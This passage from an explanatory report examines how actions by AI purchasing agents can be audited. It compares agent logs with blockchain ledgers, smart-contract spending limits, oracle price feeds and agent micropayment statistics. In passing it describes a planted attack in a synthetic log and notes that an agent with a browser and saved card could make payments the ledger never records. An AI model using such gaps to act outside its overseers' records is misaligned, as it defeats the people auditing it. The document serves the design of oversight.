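Since software detected most alterations by comparing the two logs, auditors should leave as much of the checking as possible to software, which needs records with clearly labelled fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a synthetic log and looked for the entry showing that a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of labelled fields returned just the correct entry. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so a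 real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

Amounts, recipients and approvals fit into such fields, but reasons are harder to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its format varies between providers, it can reveal confidential information, and some contracts may prohibit logging it. Their recorder could therefore capture a card payment made through a tool it monitors, but not why the agent chose to use the card.

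### An agent that can act only on a ledger

Defenders of the comparison can reply that these objections depend on the agent having too much freedom. Suppose the purchasing agent has no browser, card or command line, and can pay only from an account controlled by a smart contract. The contract pays at most $500 per order and only to addresses on an approved list. Before each payment, it requires proof that an availability service holds an encrypted record of the agent's request. The model is open, it runs on fixed hardware with fixed settings, and the operator commits to all its inputs in advance.

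The agent can no longer pay $900 for an order, because the contract would reject the request. Most of the seven premises now hold for payments:

| Premise | How the design meets it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data is the thing judged | A payment exists only as a ledger entry, so the list of payments is complete | Whether the goods arrived |
| Validity is a computation | The contract applies the limit and the approved list | Whether the purchase was sensible |
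| Invalid data can be refused | The contract doesn't pay until the record exists | How to undo a permitted payment that was a mistake |
| Anyone may read | Payments are public | Access to the encrypted requests, and secrecy for the payments |
| Checking happens at once | The contract checks each payment before making it | Later questions about the agent's reasons |
| Many independent readers | Every full node checks the payments | Who can afford to rerun the model |
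| Checking is cheap and mechanical | Every node applies the same short rule | Anything the rule doesn't express |

For payments, this is stronger than an ordinary audit. Anyone can list every payment from the account and confirm that each complied with the rule, without relying on the operator, its bank or an auditor. The contract also prevents violations instead of just revealing them. Nobody needs to read a transcript to settle a dispute that is only about amounts and recipients.

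Alves and colleagues consider verifiable models most valuable in similar cases, such as agents that trade or manage funds on a ledger, and models that settle insurance claims or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These actions are hard to reverse, or the parties don't trust each other, so verification can be worth the extra work. Zwicker reports that in May 2026 an AI agent received a bounty through a system that separately checked its identity, inputs and published commitment, with no trusted intermediary. The payment took place on Base Sepolia, a test network, so it shows that the parts can work together but not how they perform when real money is at stake.

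### Information from outside the ledger

Even this agent needs the price of toner. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains why a smart contract can't look up the price on a website. All the nodes must get the same result when they repeat a computation, but a website may return different prices at different times. Someone therefore has to supply the price as data, and the contract can't check whether it is correct. Blockchain financial services lost more than $400 million in 41 attacks on such data feeds in 2022.

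*SoK* (2019), a survey of blockchain uses, points out that an outside source may give one answer when a contract runs and a different one during a later audit, so the auditor can't confirm what information the contract acted on. The signed tool logs planned for EigenAI would preserve a record of what the agent received, but a signed price can still be wrong, and the agent might pay $450 for toner worth $45 without breaking any rule in the contract.

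The agent's owner would then struggle to recover the payment. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, emphasises that blockchain transactions are irreversible and that there is no standard way to record why an agent made one. The owner could use the ledger to prove that the payment was made, but not to find out why the agent made it.

### How far such settings extend

Agents had made more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain alone by October 2026, according to research by the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in Grigera Naón (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how these payments work. An agent requests something from a web service, which replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the service grants access once the payment settles. The agent doesn't need an account with the service or human approval.

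The amounts are small. Agents had made over 165 million such payments, including those on other blockchains. The payments totaled more than $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average. In 87% of them, the agent paid between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Agents mostly bought answers from AI models, and after that data and search services. The $900 order is about 3,000 times the average payment.

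These payments also meet the seven premises less fully than the hypothetical agent does. The ledger shows that an agent paid three cents for a search, but not whether the results were any good, because they arrive outside the ledger. Asking a person to approve each three-cent payment would make no sense, but without an approval or a spending rule on the ledger, nobody can tell from it whether the agent had permission to pay. An agent that uses such a wallet may also have a browser and a saved card, which it could use to make payments that the ledger doesn't record.

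In another respect, the defenders' argument applies beyond blockchains. Its main strength is that a payment on a ledger and its record are the same thing. This is also true of a transfer between two accounts at one bank, a seat reservation in an airline's booking system or a change to a shared code repository. The bank's list of transfers is complete even if the agent's log is empty. A bank could falsify its list more easily than anyone could falsify a public blockchain, but many auditors would accept that risk.

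The comparison with blockchains therefore works for an action under four conditions. The action must take effect only through an entry in a record that the operator doesn't control. The agent must have no other way to produce the same effect. Software must be able to decide from recorded data whether the action was allowed. And whoever keeps the record must be able to refuse the entry before the action takes effect.

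An agent that buys office supplies can meet these conditions for its payments, but not for its choice of supplier or what it says while negotiating. An agent that emails documents can come close to meeting them if a gateway checks every message against an approval and the agent has no other connection to the outside. An agent with a command line and open internet access is much further from meeting them because no single record covers everything it can change.
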